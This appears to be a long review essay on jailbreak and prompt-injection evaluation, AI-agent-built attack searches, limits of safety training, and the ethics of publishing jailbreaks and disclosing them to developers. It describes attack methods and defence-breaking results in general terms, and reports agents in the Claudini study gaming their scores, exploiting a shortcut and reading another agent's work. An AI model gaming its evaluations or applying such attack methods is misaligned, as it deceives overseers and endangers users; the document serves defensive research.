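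Cryptographers can sometimes go beyond testing and prove that a system resists every attacker with a given amount of computing power. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, see little hope of such proofs for language models, because nobody has a formal definition of harmful output or a limit on what an attacker may type. Prompt injection is a partial exception. Some AI agents choose all their actions before they read any untrusted material, so text hidden in that material can't add a new one. This guarantee comes from the design and doesn't depend on a search. But such designs suit only some tasks, and they don't protect against jailbreaks, where the user makes the harmful request directly.

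### Why fixed prompts overstate robustness

The cheapest way to test a model is static evaluation, which means sending it a fixed set of harmful prompts and counting the harmful answers. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes an example. In September 2026, Scale AI, a company that sells red teaming, sent six models 1,849 prompts written by people who wanted help with cyberattacks or pretended to. A model with public weights did worst, giving harmful answers to 44% of the prompts. Every leading model with secret weights gave harmful answers to fewer than 16%, and the best two to fewer than 1%.

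Every model received the same prompts, so the comparison between them is informative. But the 1% figure is a poor guide to what a determined attacker would achieve, because nobody changed a prompt after seeing it fail. A real attacker can use an adaptive attack, one designed or adjusted to defeat a particular defence. Security researchers have long assumed that attackers know how a defence works, a principle that dates from 1883.

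Researchers working on image classifiers learned slowly that surviving an automated search does not show that a model is safe. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes classifiers that were more accurate than people but often did no better than random guessing once an attacker made small changes to the images. Many researchers published defences, which others regularly broke with variants of simple, known attacks. Adversarial training helped only when it kept generating new attacks, and only against attacks of the kind used in training.

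In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2025, first released in 2024), Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion showed that the same was true of chatbots. They adjusted their attack to each model and tried it on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. GPT-4 judged that it succeeded on all 50 with every model they report. Earlier studies had found much lower success rates, such as 16% for Claude 3 Haiku and 38% for Llama-2-70B-Chat. For the model that Mazeika and colleagues had trained against GCG, the earlier rate was 61%, and GCG had succeeded on only 5.9% of requests.

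Some of the earlier studies used other requests and judges, so the size of the increase isn't exact. GPT-4 also wrongly flagged about 20% of Claude 2.1's responses. But the attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat shows the same effect within a single study. Its simplest version never succeeded, a stronger version succeeded on half the requests, and the full version succeeded on all of them. If Andriushchenko and colleagues had stopped after the first version, they would have reported a perfectly robust model. These models are all old now, so the figures are less relevant today than the lesson about testing.

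### Twelve defences tested again

*The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by 14 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, describes the largest test of this kind. The researchers attacked 12 defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The defences included adding instructions to the prompt, training the model on known attacks, screening text with a classifier, and relying on information hidden from the attacker. For each defence, the researchers chose an attack, adapted it and ran it with plenty of computing power. They checked the successful attacks by hand.

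Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Attacks succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests against circuit breakers, the method that had kept every attack's success rate below 10% in Zou, Phan and colleagues' main tests on Llama 3. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed prompts to 96%. Another defence, MELON, failed 76% of the time when the attacking program had no information about it, and 95% when the program had a full description.

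The next table covers seven defences against prompt injection, each tested with two models. "Fixed" gives the success rate of a standard prompt, and "adaptive" gives the rate for a search of up to 800 queries. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks Gemini completed with each defence in place.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
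|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed prompt never worked, even when the model had no defence, but the adaptive search broke all eight systems between 47% and 81% of the time. (Protect AI's figures leave out some tasks that its filter made impossible.) Testing with the fixed prompt alone would have made the eight systems look equally safe. PIGuard did best with Gemini, but it also cut the number of ordinary tasks Gemini completed by nearly half.

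The results for GPT-5 Mini are less bleak than the paper's overall message. The researchers believe a larger budget would break it too, which is plausible, but they didn't test this. Some defences also slowed attacks without stopping them. The median successful search against Gemini took 13 queries with no defence and 46 with PIGuard. The researchers tested only two of the 12 defences against jailbreaks, so the evidence is mostly about prompt injection.

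They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Both people and the search program attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each of these, while the program succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because many contestants attempted each scenario independently and the program had only one run at each. Three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75% and the program beat the other two, so it was already better than some committed individuals.

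A developer in 2025 who used only automated attacks would have missed weaknesses that people could find. GPT-Red later beat human contestants in a different set of scenarios, so the gap may since have closed or reversed. The researchers recommend using both automated and human attacks, and giving human testers the details of any defence they attack. They describe a good evaluation as one in which the evaluators try as hard as they can to break the defence and fail, though even this doesn't prove that the defence is robust.

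### AI agents that write new attacks

Adapting an attack to each defence takes expert time, which is one reason researchers often skip it. *Claudini*, released in March 2026 and later revised, tested whether AI agents, language models that write and run code by themselves, could do this work. The agents wrote programs that search for adversarial suffixes using a model's weights, as GCG does, rather than writing jailbreak prompts themselves. Each agent started with a library of more than 30 existing search methods and their scores. It then wrote a new program, tested it with a fixed amount of computing power, studied the result and tried again.

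The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights that checks whether a message breaks a safety policy. Two agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked separately, each practising on a single harmful request. The researchers then tried the agents' programs on 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best program from one run got 80% of them past the safeguard and the best from the other got 75%, compared with 47.5% for the best existing method.

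An attack counted as a success if the safeguard labelled a harmful request as safe. A model behind the safeguard might still refuse to answer, so the figures don't mean that anyone obtained weapons advice. The researchers picked each run's best program by its success on the 40 test requests. The highest of about 100 results is usually somewhat lucky, though the best existing method was also the highest of 33. Two separate runs gave similar results, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

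A second experiment is better evidence that the agents had improved the search itself. The agents developed programs on three small models, trying to make each one produce random tokens. The researchers then used these programs for prompt injection against the largest version of MetaSecAlign, which the agents had never practised on. The best programs succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best earlier method succeeded on 82% after another program had tuned its settings.

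Most of the progress came from combining published ideas and adjusting settings, and new ideas were rare. The agents also depended heavily on their library. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 reduced its loss to 0.12 with the full library, but only to 2.12 with just GCG and internet access. GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 with the library and 6.03 without it. The researchers suspect that their setup limited the agents, because they had to run a complete attack to test each idea, while a person could have examined smaller steps.

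The agents sometimes improved their scores without improving the attack. Late in one run, Claude ran out of useful changes and began exceeding the test's limits and searching for lucky random starting points. This reduced the loss on the practice request but didn't help on new ones. GPT-5.5 found an unintended shortcut within eight attempts, and the researchers told it to stop using it. In another run, it detected a Claude agent using the same computers, read that agent's work and tried to build on it. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

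When safety testing is left to agents, an agent that games its score can make a defence look weaker than it is, and it has less time to look for real weaknesses. The 40 new requests exposed the gaming in these episodes because the agents couldn't practise on them.

### Should every defence have to survive such a search?

*Claudini* argues that attacks developed by agents should be the minimum test for any new defence, and that claims of robustness aren't credible if a defence fails it. The paper's results support the second claim fairly well. An agent can adapt an attack with little expert help, so developers no longer have a good excuse for testing only against old methods with their default settings. If a search like this breaks a defence, attackers with similar tools probably can too.

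Whether a failure matters depends on what the developer claimed. These searches need the target's weights, so they are a more realistic test for a model with public weights than for a commercial system whose weights are secret. A filter that takes little compute and blocks careless attackers may be worth having even if stronger attacks get past it. *The Attacker Moves Second* makes this point about the classifiers its attacks broke.

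Passing an automated search would show less than failing one. The agents in *Claudini* improved one family of attacks, which add a suffix to a request, and relied mostly on known ideas. A defence could withstand all of these attacks and still fail against a jailbreak written as ordinary conversation. Developers may also train against whatever test becomes the minimum requirement, as happened with fixed prompts. Agents running on newer models may do better than those in the study, so a pass in 2026 could soon be out of date. It still seems reasonable to require the test, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof that a model is safe.

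### Testing without shared standards

A broader criticism is that red teaming reassures the public and regulators without showing much about safety. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six exercises, five by AI companies and one at the DEF CON hacker conference. The exercises differed in what they tested, who did the testing and what counted as a finding. Only half led to published examples of harmful behaviour. Companies usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers but not what they spent on experts.

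Vague goals also affected what testers found. Some testers with limited time kept attacking areas where success was easy, so harder attacks may have gone untried. A US executive order on AI mentioned red teaming eight times without specifying who should take part or how to report the results. Feffer and colleagues conclude that offering red teaming as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater". They propose questions to answer for each exercise, including which version of the model it covers, what resources the testers have, whether real attackers would have the same resources, and who is responsible for fixing any problems found.

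They could study only what companies had made public, and they acknowledge that companies may do useful work in private. Microsoft's red team partly replies in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). It calls some scepticism healthy, but argues that red teaming should go beyond standard tests of a model and imitate real attacks on the whole product. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) finds that most current work still focuses too narrowly on technical flaws in models. It also considers red teaming a small part of what safety requires.

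Later studies have answered some of the questions on Feffer and colleagues' list. For example, Sharma and colleagues reported who attacked Anthropic's classifiers, for how long and for what reward, and how often the tested version refused normal requests. These details let readers judge how much the result shows.

Rando and colleagues think the difficulty is more fundamental than poor reporting. Researchers on image classifiers had agreed on a precise, if artificial, task. For instance, an attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 255, and succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. Jailbreak researchers have no comparable standard task. Companies also update their models without notice, so two teams may attack different systems under the same name. And if a developer uses an output filter that resembles the judge, the filter will block the responses the judge would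 have flagged. The defence then gets a nearly perfect score, even if the filter and the judge miss the same harmful responses.

Rando and colleagues consider several objections. One is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images correctly, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs whatever the prompt. They reply that a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so it is hard to say which outputs the model must avoid. Another objection is that the field now looks less successful because it has moved from artificial problems to real ones. They accept that research on real systems is valuable when the potential harm is clear, but still want researchers to work on narrower, exactly defined problems where they can measure progress.

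### Can training make harmful behaviour impossible to reach?

A mathematical argument suggests that failed searches may miss weaknesses that are certain to exist. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, some prompt can bring out any behaviour that training has made rare but not removed. They treat a model P as a mixture of a badly behaved source of text, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

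P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Safety training makes α, the weight of the bad source, very small. But a prompt changes the weights, because the model continues text in the manner of what it has just read. After a prompt s, Bayes' rule gives the odds of the bad source as

[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)].

Text more typical of the bad source increases these odds. If each sentence of such text adds an average of β to their logarithm, the two sources become equally likely after about

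(1/β) log(1/α)

sentences, and the bad source soon dominates after that. Suppose α is one in a billion and β is 5. About four sentences are then enough. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer would add fewer than one and a half sentences.

Wolf and colleagues call the longer prompt a "silver lining", since a limit on prompt length could in theory protect a well-trained model, but the example shows why this isn't very reassuring. They also found early signs that RLHF makes β about five times larger. If so, the training would make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out with a prompt, though they leave this as a conjecture.

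The theorem applies to real models only if they resemble such a mixture. It assumes that the bad source stays bad after any prompt, and that the two sources remain distinguishable however long the text gets. Nobody can extract these sources from a model, so Wolf and colleagues substituted a version of Llama 2 that they had trained to misbehave for the bad one. The original model's behaviour then changed roughly as predicted, after about three sentences. But they tested only disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are matters of tone and opinion. Giving instructions for a weapon also requires knowledge, which developers could try to keep out of a model.

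The proof also covers only the model. A separate classifier can stop a harmful reply after the model has started to write it, and the theorem doesn't establish whether any prompt can get past both. It is therefore a good reason not to rely on safety training alone, but a weaker reason to expect every protected system to fail.

### The rising cost of an attack

A system that someone can eventually break may still be much safer than one that anyone can break in minutes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since 2023 and published some of the results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. AISI's experts needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives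 clearest picture yet*, describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours.

AISI also found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The 40-fold increase compares two models on one kind of request, so it isn't an industry average. According to the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, breaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. *State of Jailbreaks* attributes the improvement to developers' effort and investment rather than to more capable models. This would explain why protection is strongest against the kinds of misuse that worry developers most.

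Rando and colleagues anticipated this kind of evidence. Although they accept that newer models may be harder to attack, they say developers have reduced ordinary failures but "barely improved" resistance to the worst attacks. AISI's figures count somewhat against this, because they measure how long experts took to find a technique that worked across many requests. Several hours of work is still a small obstacle for a skilled attacker with a serious purpose, though it is a larger one for the many people who lack AISI's experience, at least until an expert publishes a working prompt or an automated attacker finds one for them.

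More recent tests suggest that the differences between companies remain large. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. The low prices are firm evidence that the first two models are weak. For the other two, the test gives only a minimum price, which a better search could lower.

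## Should jailbreak methods and prompts be published?

People can copy a published jailbreak in seconds even if experts needed hours to find it, so publishing one can remove much of the protection a model gets from being hard to jailbreak. But outsiders learn most of what they know about which safety measures fail from published attacks. Researchers disagree about how to weigh this risk against the benefit, and have released very different amounts of material.

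### What there is to publish

Someone who has found a jailbreak can announce that a model has a weakness, describe the general method, release the code, publish prompts that work, or publish the model's harmful replies. A good reason for publishing one of these may not apply to the others.

Customers and regulators mostly need to know that a weakness exists and how serious it is. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) published little more than that in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They tested eight models with public weights on 264 harmful requests and found that known jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65%. They described their approach in general terms but withheld the prompts, templates, code and detailed settings, both to avoid helping attackers and to stop developers from fitting their models to the test.

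This secrecy makes one result hard to interpret. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may be robust, may have misunderstood the disguised requests, or may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. The judge may also have made mistakes. An outsider would need the prompts and replies to check these explanations, but only authorised auditors and trusted researchers can get them.

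Researchers who want to build a defence or check a claim need at least the method, but they seldom need the harmful replies to be published. Souly and colleagues, for example, could recheck the Scots Gaelic jailbreak by using the published method to generate new replies.

Occasionally, researchers study the exact wording of a jailbreak prompt. *Blind Compliance* (2026) compares a well-known jailbreak with the language of coercive control, a pattern of abuse in relationships, and reproduces the prompt because the analysis depends on its text. The researchers also reasoned that the prompt already circulated freely and that its creator had publicly taken credit for it. These last two reasons would not justify printing a new, unseen jailbreak.

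*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) comes with a library of fill-in-the-blank jailbreak templates with all harmful content removed. This keeps offensive text out of the release but does little to prevent misuse, because an attacker already knows what to ask for and lacks only the template. *TurboFuzzLLM* argues that full disclosure is essential, yet limits access to its templates to verified researchers. These positions are compatible because its arguments for disclosure, that the methods are simple and already documented and that developers need to know about them, support publishing the method but not a set of finished templates.

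*ADVERSA* (2026) similarly names the general strategies that worked, which were already in the literature, but withholds the exact prompts on the grounds that they would help attackers more than researchers. Researchers can request the prompts.

### Three decisions

Before publishing GCG in July 2023, Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They then released the method and the code. The paper quotes only fragments of the suffixes to reduce harm, but it shows some of the models' harmful replies.

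The researchers gave two main reasons for publishing. The techniques were straightforward and had appeared in similar forms before, so any dedicated team could eventually have discovered the attack. Handmade jailbreaks were also already widespread, so releasing another kind would add little harm "for the time being". The researchers expected the risk to grow as more people used language models and the models began to act autonomously.

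Any dedicated team could plausibly have found GCG, but several capable teams had tried similar searches and failed. Publication also gave the attack to people without that dedication. Withholding the full suffixes did little to prevent this, since anyone with the code and a suitable computer could make new ones. Zou and colleagues expected their printed examples to stop working once the companies knew about them, but one of the team's strings still worked when Willison (2023) tried it on ChatGPT on 27 July.

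*Claudini*, which used AI agents to write new programs that search for suffixes, released all the attack programs the agents discovered, along with its evaluation code. The paper describes the potential for serious misuse as limited because the programs need the target model's weights and weren't a "step change" in strength. It also argues that the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone publishes them, so secrecy helps only the attackers who would find them anyway.

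The programs need a model's weights, which makes it hard to attack a commercial model directly. But anyone can download GPT-OSS-Safeguard, the filter that the agents attacked. If a company used this filter to protect a model whose weights are secret, an attacker could practise on a private copy of the filter. The programs also did much better against this filter than any earlier method, which casts some doubt on the description of them as no step change.

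OpenAI made a different choice with GPT-Red, its automated attacker for prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues described the training method and published the results, but OpenAI keeps the model private. OpenAI said in its announcement that it does this to keep the malicious abilities trained into GPT-Red away from attackers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports that the company will not release the model.

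Describing GPT-Red's method is less risky than describing GCG's was, because GPT-Red started from one of OpenAI's best models and took so much computing power to train that few organisations could afford to repeat the work. In The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*, the OpenAI researcher Chris Choquette-Choo says that people couldn't easily train such an attacker from the published idea.

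OpenAI published some of GPT-Red's attacks but not GPT-Red itself, while Zou and colleagues released the code for their attack, GCG, and withheld most of the prompts. That code can produce any number of suffixes, so withholding a few is nearly pointless. OpenAI's examples worked on its older models and failed on GPT-5.6, but Wallace and colleagues also say that one style of attack works reliably against a wide range of models. If these include other companies' products, the examples carry more risk for those companies than for OpenAI.

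Keeping GPT-Red private also has drawbacks. Other developers can't use it to test or train their models, and outsiders can't check how well GPT-5.6 resists it. Keeping it private also gives OpenAI a tool its competitors lack, which suits the company's commercial interests as well as its stated concern about misuse.

### Would attackers find it anyway?

Researchers sometimes discover the same attack independently. Wallace and colleagues note that another group found one of GPT-Red's most effective kinds of injection at about the same time. This shows that a capable team could find the technique without reading about GPT-Red, but it doesn't show that an ordinary criminal could.

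*Claudini* gives stronger evidence that published work helps attackers. Its agents relied heavily on their library of earlier attacks. In one run, an agent combined ideas from two published methods that had succeeded on 30% and 40% of the test requests, and the resulting program succeeded on 75%. This weakens the claim that attackers would do just as well without publications. It isn't an argument against every release, because developers can use the same library to test their defences.

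Jailbreak papers that each add little to what is already public can together become very useful to an attacker, especially one with an AI agent that can read them all. This is a problem for the argument that a release adds little because so much is already public. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which includes the work on JailbreakBench, points out that the code for most jailbreak attacks is open, so malicious users already have the means to make jailbreaks. This is true, but each new release makes the argument more convincing for the next one.

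Researchers used to be able to make a published method harder to use by withholding the code. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much weaker this protection has become. In its system, AI agents read a jailbreak paper, plan a program, write it and check it against the paper. The agents reproduced 30 attacks in an average of 28.2 minutes each. They could also consult the original code for 22 of the attacks, but had only the paper for the other eight.

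The success rates of the reproduced attacks typically differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points in either direction, and the largest difference was 20 points. The reproduced rates were only 0.26 points higher on average, but this understates the errors because large ones in opposite directions cancelled out.

Fang and colleagues also tried reproducing five attacks with and without the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code. The code added about 5 percentage points for simple template-based attacks and 48.6 for one complicated attack. The five included some of the attacks with the largest gains in the main test, so the average gain probably exaggerates the value of code. Withholding code still makes some attacks less effective, but attackers no longer need to be good programmers to work without it.

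The system used commercial models that have since been replaced, and newer ones may do better. The researchers didn't test attacks that need a model's weights. They released their code but acknowledged that it could make misuse easier.

### What is known about misuse

Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* describes a 2026 case that the security company Cato Networks investigated. In March, someone using the name Trim posted a tutorial on a Russian-language forum with six ways to get past Claude's refusals. By 21 June, Trim was advertising a product that used jailbroken Claude, another AI model and 14 ordinary scanning programs to look for weaknesses in websites. Trim had bought access to Claude from an unofficial reseller for $4.

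The article describes Trim's own conversational tricks and a prompt derived from leaked instructions for one of Anthropic's models, and it traces none of this to a research paper. This supports the claim in *Blind Compliance* that jailbreaks already spread through their own communities, so academic secrecy wouldn't stop them. The article also shows how a technique can reach less skilled people, because a buyer of the finished product wouldn't need to understand the jailbreaks inside it.

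We can't tell from this case how often criminals use published research. Trim may have learned from papers without saying so, and many attackers don't advertise their methods. It's also unclear how much the jailbreaks contributed to the product, which also relied on ordinary scanning software. Trim claimed that one trick worked 90% of the time, but a seller has a reason to exaggerate. Even if published research often led to crimes, it would be hard to collect evidence that it led to a particular one, because we can't tell from a working prompt where its user found the idea.

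### Does publication lead to repairs?

How much harm publishing does depends on when attackers would have found the technique themselves and when developers will fix the weakness. Suppose attackers would need a year and a fix takes three months. If a researcher publishes the technique immediately, attackers can use it for three months. If the researcher instead tells the developer privately and waits for the fix before publishing, the technique will no longer work by the time attackers learn of it. Security researchers often handle ordinary software flaws this way.

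If a weakness can't be repaired and attackers would need a year to find it themselves, publishing at once gives them a year's head start, and waiting three months only reduces that to nine months. If they would find it within a week anyway, publishing gives them at most an extra week. The lack of a repair therefore matters most when attackers are unlikely to find the weakness soon.

Zou and colleagues thought it was unclear how, "if at all", anyone could adequately address the problem underlying their attack. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise calls jailbreak findings of its kind "inherently complex to fix". A company can quickly block one prompt, but a method may produce thousands more.

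Fang and colleagues found that repairs have been uneven. When they ran the 30 reproduced attacks on GPT-5.1, six never succeeded, including TAP and another method from 2023, but a method published in October 2024 still succeeded on 78% of the requests. OpenAI has since released more robust models, and the study doesn't establish whether publication caused any of the improvements. It does show that a major company's model can still have a weakness long after that weakness was published.

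Publication has been more clearly useful for research on defences. Jain and colleagues tested filters and paraphrasing against GCG within months of its release, and Mazeika and colleagues later trained a model to resist it. Neither group could have done this without knowing how the attack worked. Published attacks also let researchers test companies' claims with tools the companies didn't choose. Without details, it can be hard to judge how serious a weakness is. There was a dispute, for example, over the jailbreak that got Claude Fable 5 banned under an export control in 2026, and Willison and others considered that jailbreak trivial.

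When a model's weights are public, warning its developer before publishing a jailbreak does little to protect copies that people have already downloaded. But people with their own copies may not need a published jailbreak, so publication mainly endangers companies that offer the model as a service.

Jailbreaks also become more dangerous as models become more capable. A jailbroken chatbot in 2023 could give bad advice or repeat information that was often available elsewhere. An AI agent can send emails, run programs and change files, so an attack on it can do damage directly. Nikhil Kandpal, who helped create GPT-Red, calls this a growing "blast radius" in SiliconANGLE's report. Zou and colleagues predicted that the risk would grow, and their prediction has held up well, so researchers in 2026 can't simply reuse their argument that publication does little harm.

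### Papers that teach nothing new

A jailbreak paper may not be worth writing even if publishing it would be harmless. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), an essay in the ICLR Blogposts collection, Rando argues that too many papers report a slightly higher success rate against models already known to be vulnerable. He compares jailbreak research to ImageNet, an image-recognition test on which researchers competed for years to improve their scores. If researchers know that role-play can jailbreak a model, they learn little from another fictional scenario. They also learn little from a small change that gets an attack past a patch, because patches usually leave the underlying weakness in place.

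Rando would still welcome papers that break a defence its developers claim is robust, or that examine new kinds of system such as agents. This distinction fits the variants of GCG quite well. Geisler and colleagues' new objective gave researchers reason to change their view of a defence, because it exposed a serious weakness in circuit breakers. Tan and colleagues' search gave them no such reason, since it brought no clear gain once a good judge scored the replies.

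In replies included in Rando's essay, some colleagues said that incremental work trains new researchers and builds knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees but thinks researchers would learn more from problems that fewer people work on. *Claudini* partly supports the colleagues' view. One of the two methods its agent combined came from *TAO-Attack* (2026), a GCG variant released with full code and a brief ethics statement. A modest improvement can therefore become part of a much better attack, which people can use to test defences or to break them.

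Others replied that systems are becoming more robust. Rando accepts this but mostly credits the complicated, secret systems that companies now build around their models, and says that resistance to the worst attacks remains unsolved. Another reply was that researchers are bad at judging the importance of their own work, so reviewers should help. Rando agrees but thinks researchers should still ask themselves the question before starting.

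Rando's argument is about the value of research and doesn't depend on jailbreaks being dangerous to publish. It still matters to the decision to publish, because people usually defend openness by saying that developers learn from papers. If a paper mainly offers another working variation of a known attack, its benefits are small, and attackers can still use that variation.

In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito found that in 2026 six major security conferences reserved the right to reject papers that didn't meet their ethics rules. One of them, USENIX Security, requires authors to describe how they reduced the risks or list those that remain. But none of the six requires every paper to discuss misuse.

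Happe and Cito also examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Of these, 57% mentioned possible misuse, but only 15% reported a specific measure to reduce it. Half released their code or printed the prompts that directed the attacks, and 7% said they had withheld or restricted access for security reasons. Nine papers described getting past a model's safeguards, and none reported telling the model's developer. The researchers may have taken precautions they didn't mention, and attack agents aren't the same as jailbreak searches. Even so, ethics statements often seem to describe a risk without changing what researchers release.

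### When each side is most convincing

Publication is easiest to justify when a finding reveals a kind of failure that affects many models, developers can act on it, and exploiting it takes expertise or computing power that few attackers have. GCG met the first two conditions but only partly the third, because its code automated much of the work that required expertise. Publication also matters more when people would otherwise have to accept a company's claims about its own product.

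The case for secrecy is strongest for a finished universal prompt that works on a current model, gets it to give dangerous help, such as with biological weapons, and has no fix. Anyone can paste the prompt into a chat window, and its exact wording may teach researchers almost nothing. AISI found that its experts needed hours instead of minutes to make such a jailbreak, and readers can learn from that finding without seeing the prompt.

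The decision is hardest for code that runs a powerful automated search, because it gives developers the most realistic test of a defence and gives attackers a tool that keeps working after companies block individual prompts. Sharing the code only with approved researchers reduces the risk, but someone has to decide whom to trust, and researchers without well-known employers may be shut out. This compromise is less effective when the paper is public, because AI agents may be able to recreate the code from the description. A researcher who wants to keep attackers from using a method may now have to leave out part of the description as well as the code, which makes it harder for other researchers to check the result.

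## What happens after a jailbreak is reported?

A researcher who finds a jailbreak can tell the developer about it before telling anyone else. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. AI companies have adopted parts of it, but it works best for flaws that a programmer can locate and repair, which most jailbreaks are not.

### How coordinated disclosure works

The researcher reports the flaw privately, the developer confirms it and prepares a fix, and the researcher publishes the details once customers can install the fix. There is usually a deadline, because a developer that could keep a flaw secret forever would have little reason to pay to fix it. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports from researchers to companies, normally publishes 45 days after the first report, even if no fix is ready.

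Repairs can be slow for ordinary software too. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) describes dozens of flaws that the company Alt Security found in programs built around a standard for connecting AI assistants to other computer systems. Developers had released fixes for the five flaws that Alt Security identified publicly, but many of those it reported only in private remained unfixed. Publicity may have sped up the repairs, or Alt Security may have waited for fixes before naming the flaws.

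A programmer usually fixes a software flaw by changing the faulty lines, and anyone can confirm the fix by running the old attack again. A jailbreak has no faulty lines to change, and its repair is usually only partial. The developer has to decide which variations of the prompt to test and how many successful attacks or wrongly refused requests to tolerate. The researcher and the developer can therefore disagree about whether a jailbreak has been fixed even if they agree on all the test results.

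### One report to many companies

In 2025, the CERT Coordination Center applied its usual procedure to two jailbreaks, one reported by David Kuszmar and the other by Jacob Liddle. According to its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), Kuszmar's jailbreak worked on chatbots from eight companies and Liddle's on seven of the same eight, with almost no change of wording. Each company had to find its own repair, whereas a software flaw that affects many products is often in a component they share, and whoever maintains that component can fix it for all of them.

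The center told five of the companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published its note on 25 April. The first five had 50 days to respond and X had 17. The note says that various companies had made statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. However, it lists a statement from only one company, DeepSeek, and gives the status of the other six, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as "unknown", so a reader can't tell which chatbots were still vulnerable.

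DeepSeek replied that the finding was a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not a flaw in the system's architecture. The list marks DeepSeek as "not affected" by Kuszmar's jailbreak, although the same note names its chatbot among those on which the jailbreak worked. With ordinary software, running the attack normally settles whether a product is affected. DeepSeek seems to have accepted that the prompts worked but disputed whether the center should list this kind of flaw.

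### Bounties, contests and invited testers

Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reports of software flaws. These didn't at first cover jailbreaks. OpenAI's programme, which opened in April 2023, excluded them. OpenAI and Anthropic later offered bounties for the jailbreaks that worried them most. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Participants had to apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and anything they found. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 the same year for universal jailbreaks of its safeguard classifiers.

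The confidentiality rules keep dangerous prompts away from attackers. They can also stop a researcher from telling anyone that a company has failed to fix a weakness, which removes the pressure that a publication deadline creates in ordinary disclosure. A bounty for universal jailbreaks gives people little reason to report narrower ones.

Anthropic opened another channel in the summer of 2026. Its announcement, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), invites researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of the Claude Fable 5 model through HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations. The channel covers only jailbreaks related to cybersecurity, and the announcement doesn't mention payment.

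Public contests are open to more people. Gray Swan, which tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, runs the Arena, an online platform where people compete for prizes by attacking AI systems. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's largest competition began in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. That competition was about prompt injection, so it wasn't a channel for reporting jailbreaks.

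Contestants may use AI agents, but a person has to direct each one. Anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't is barred from this and future contests. All models on the public Arena have their safeguards switched on. Gray Swan also runs private contests, sometimes with unprotected models, for vetted participants who sign nondisclosure agreements.

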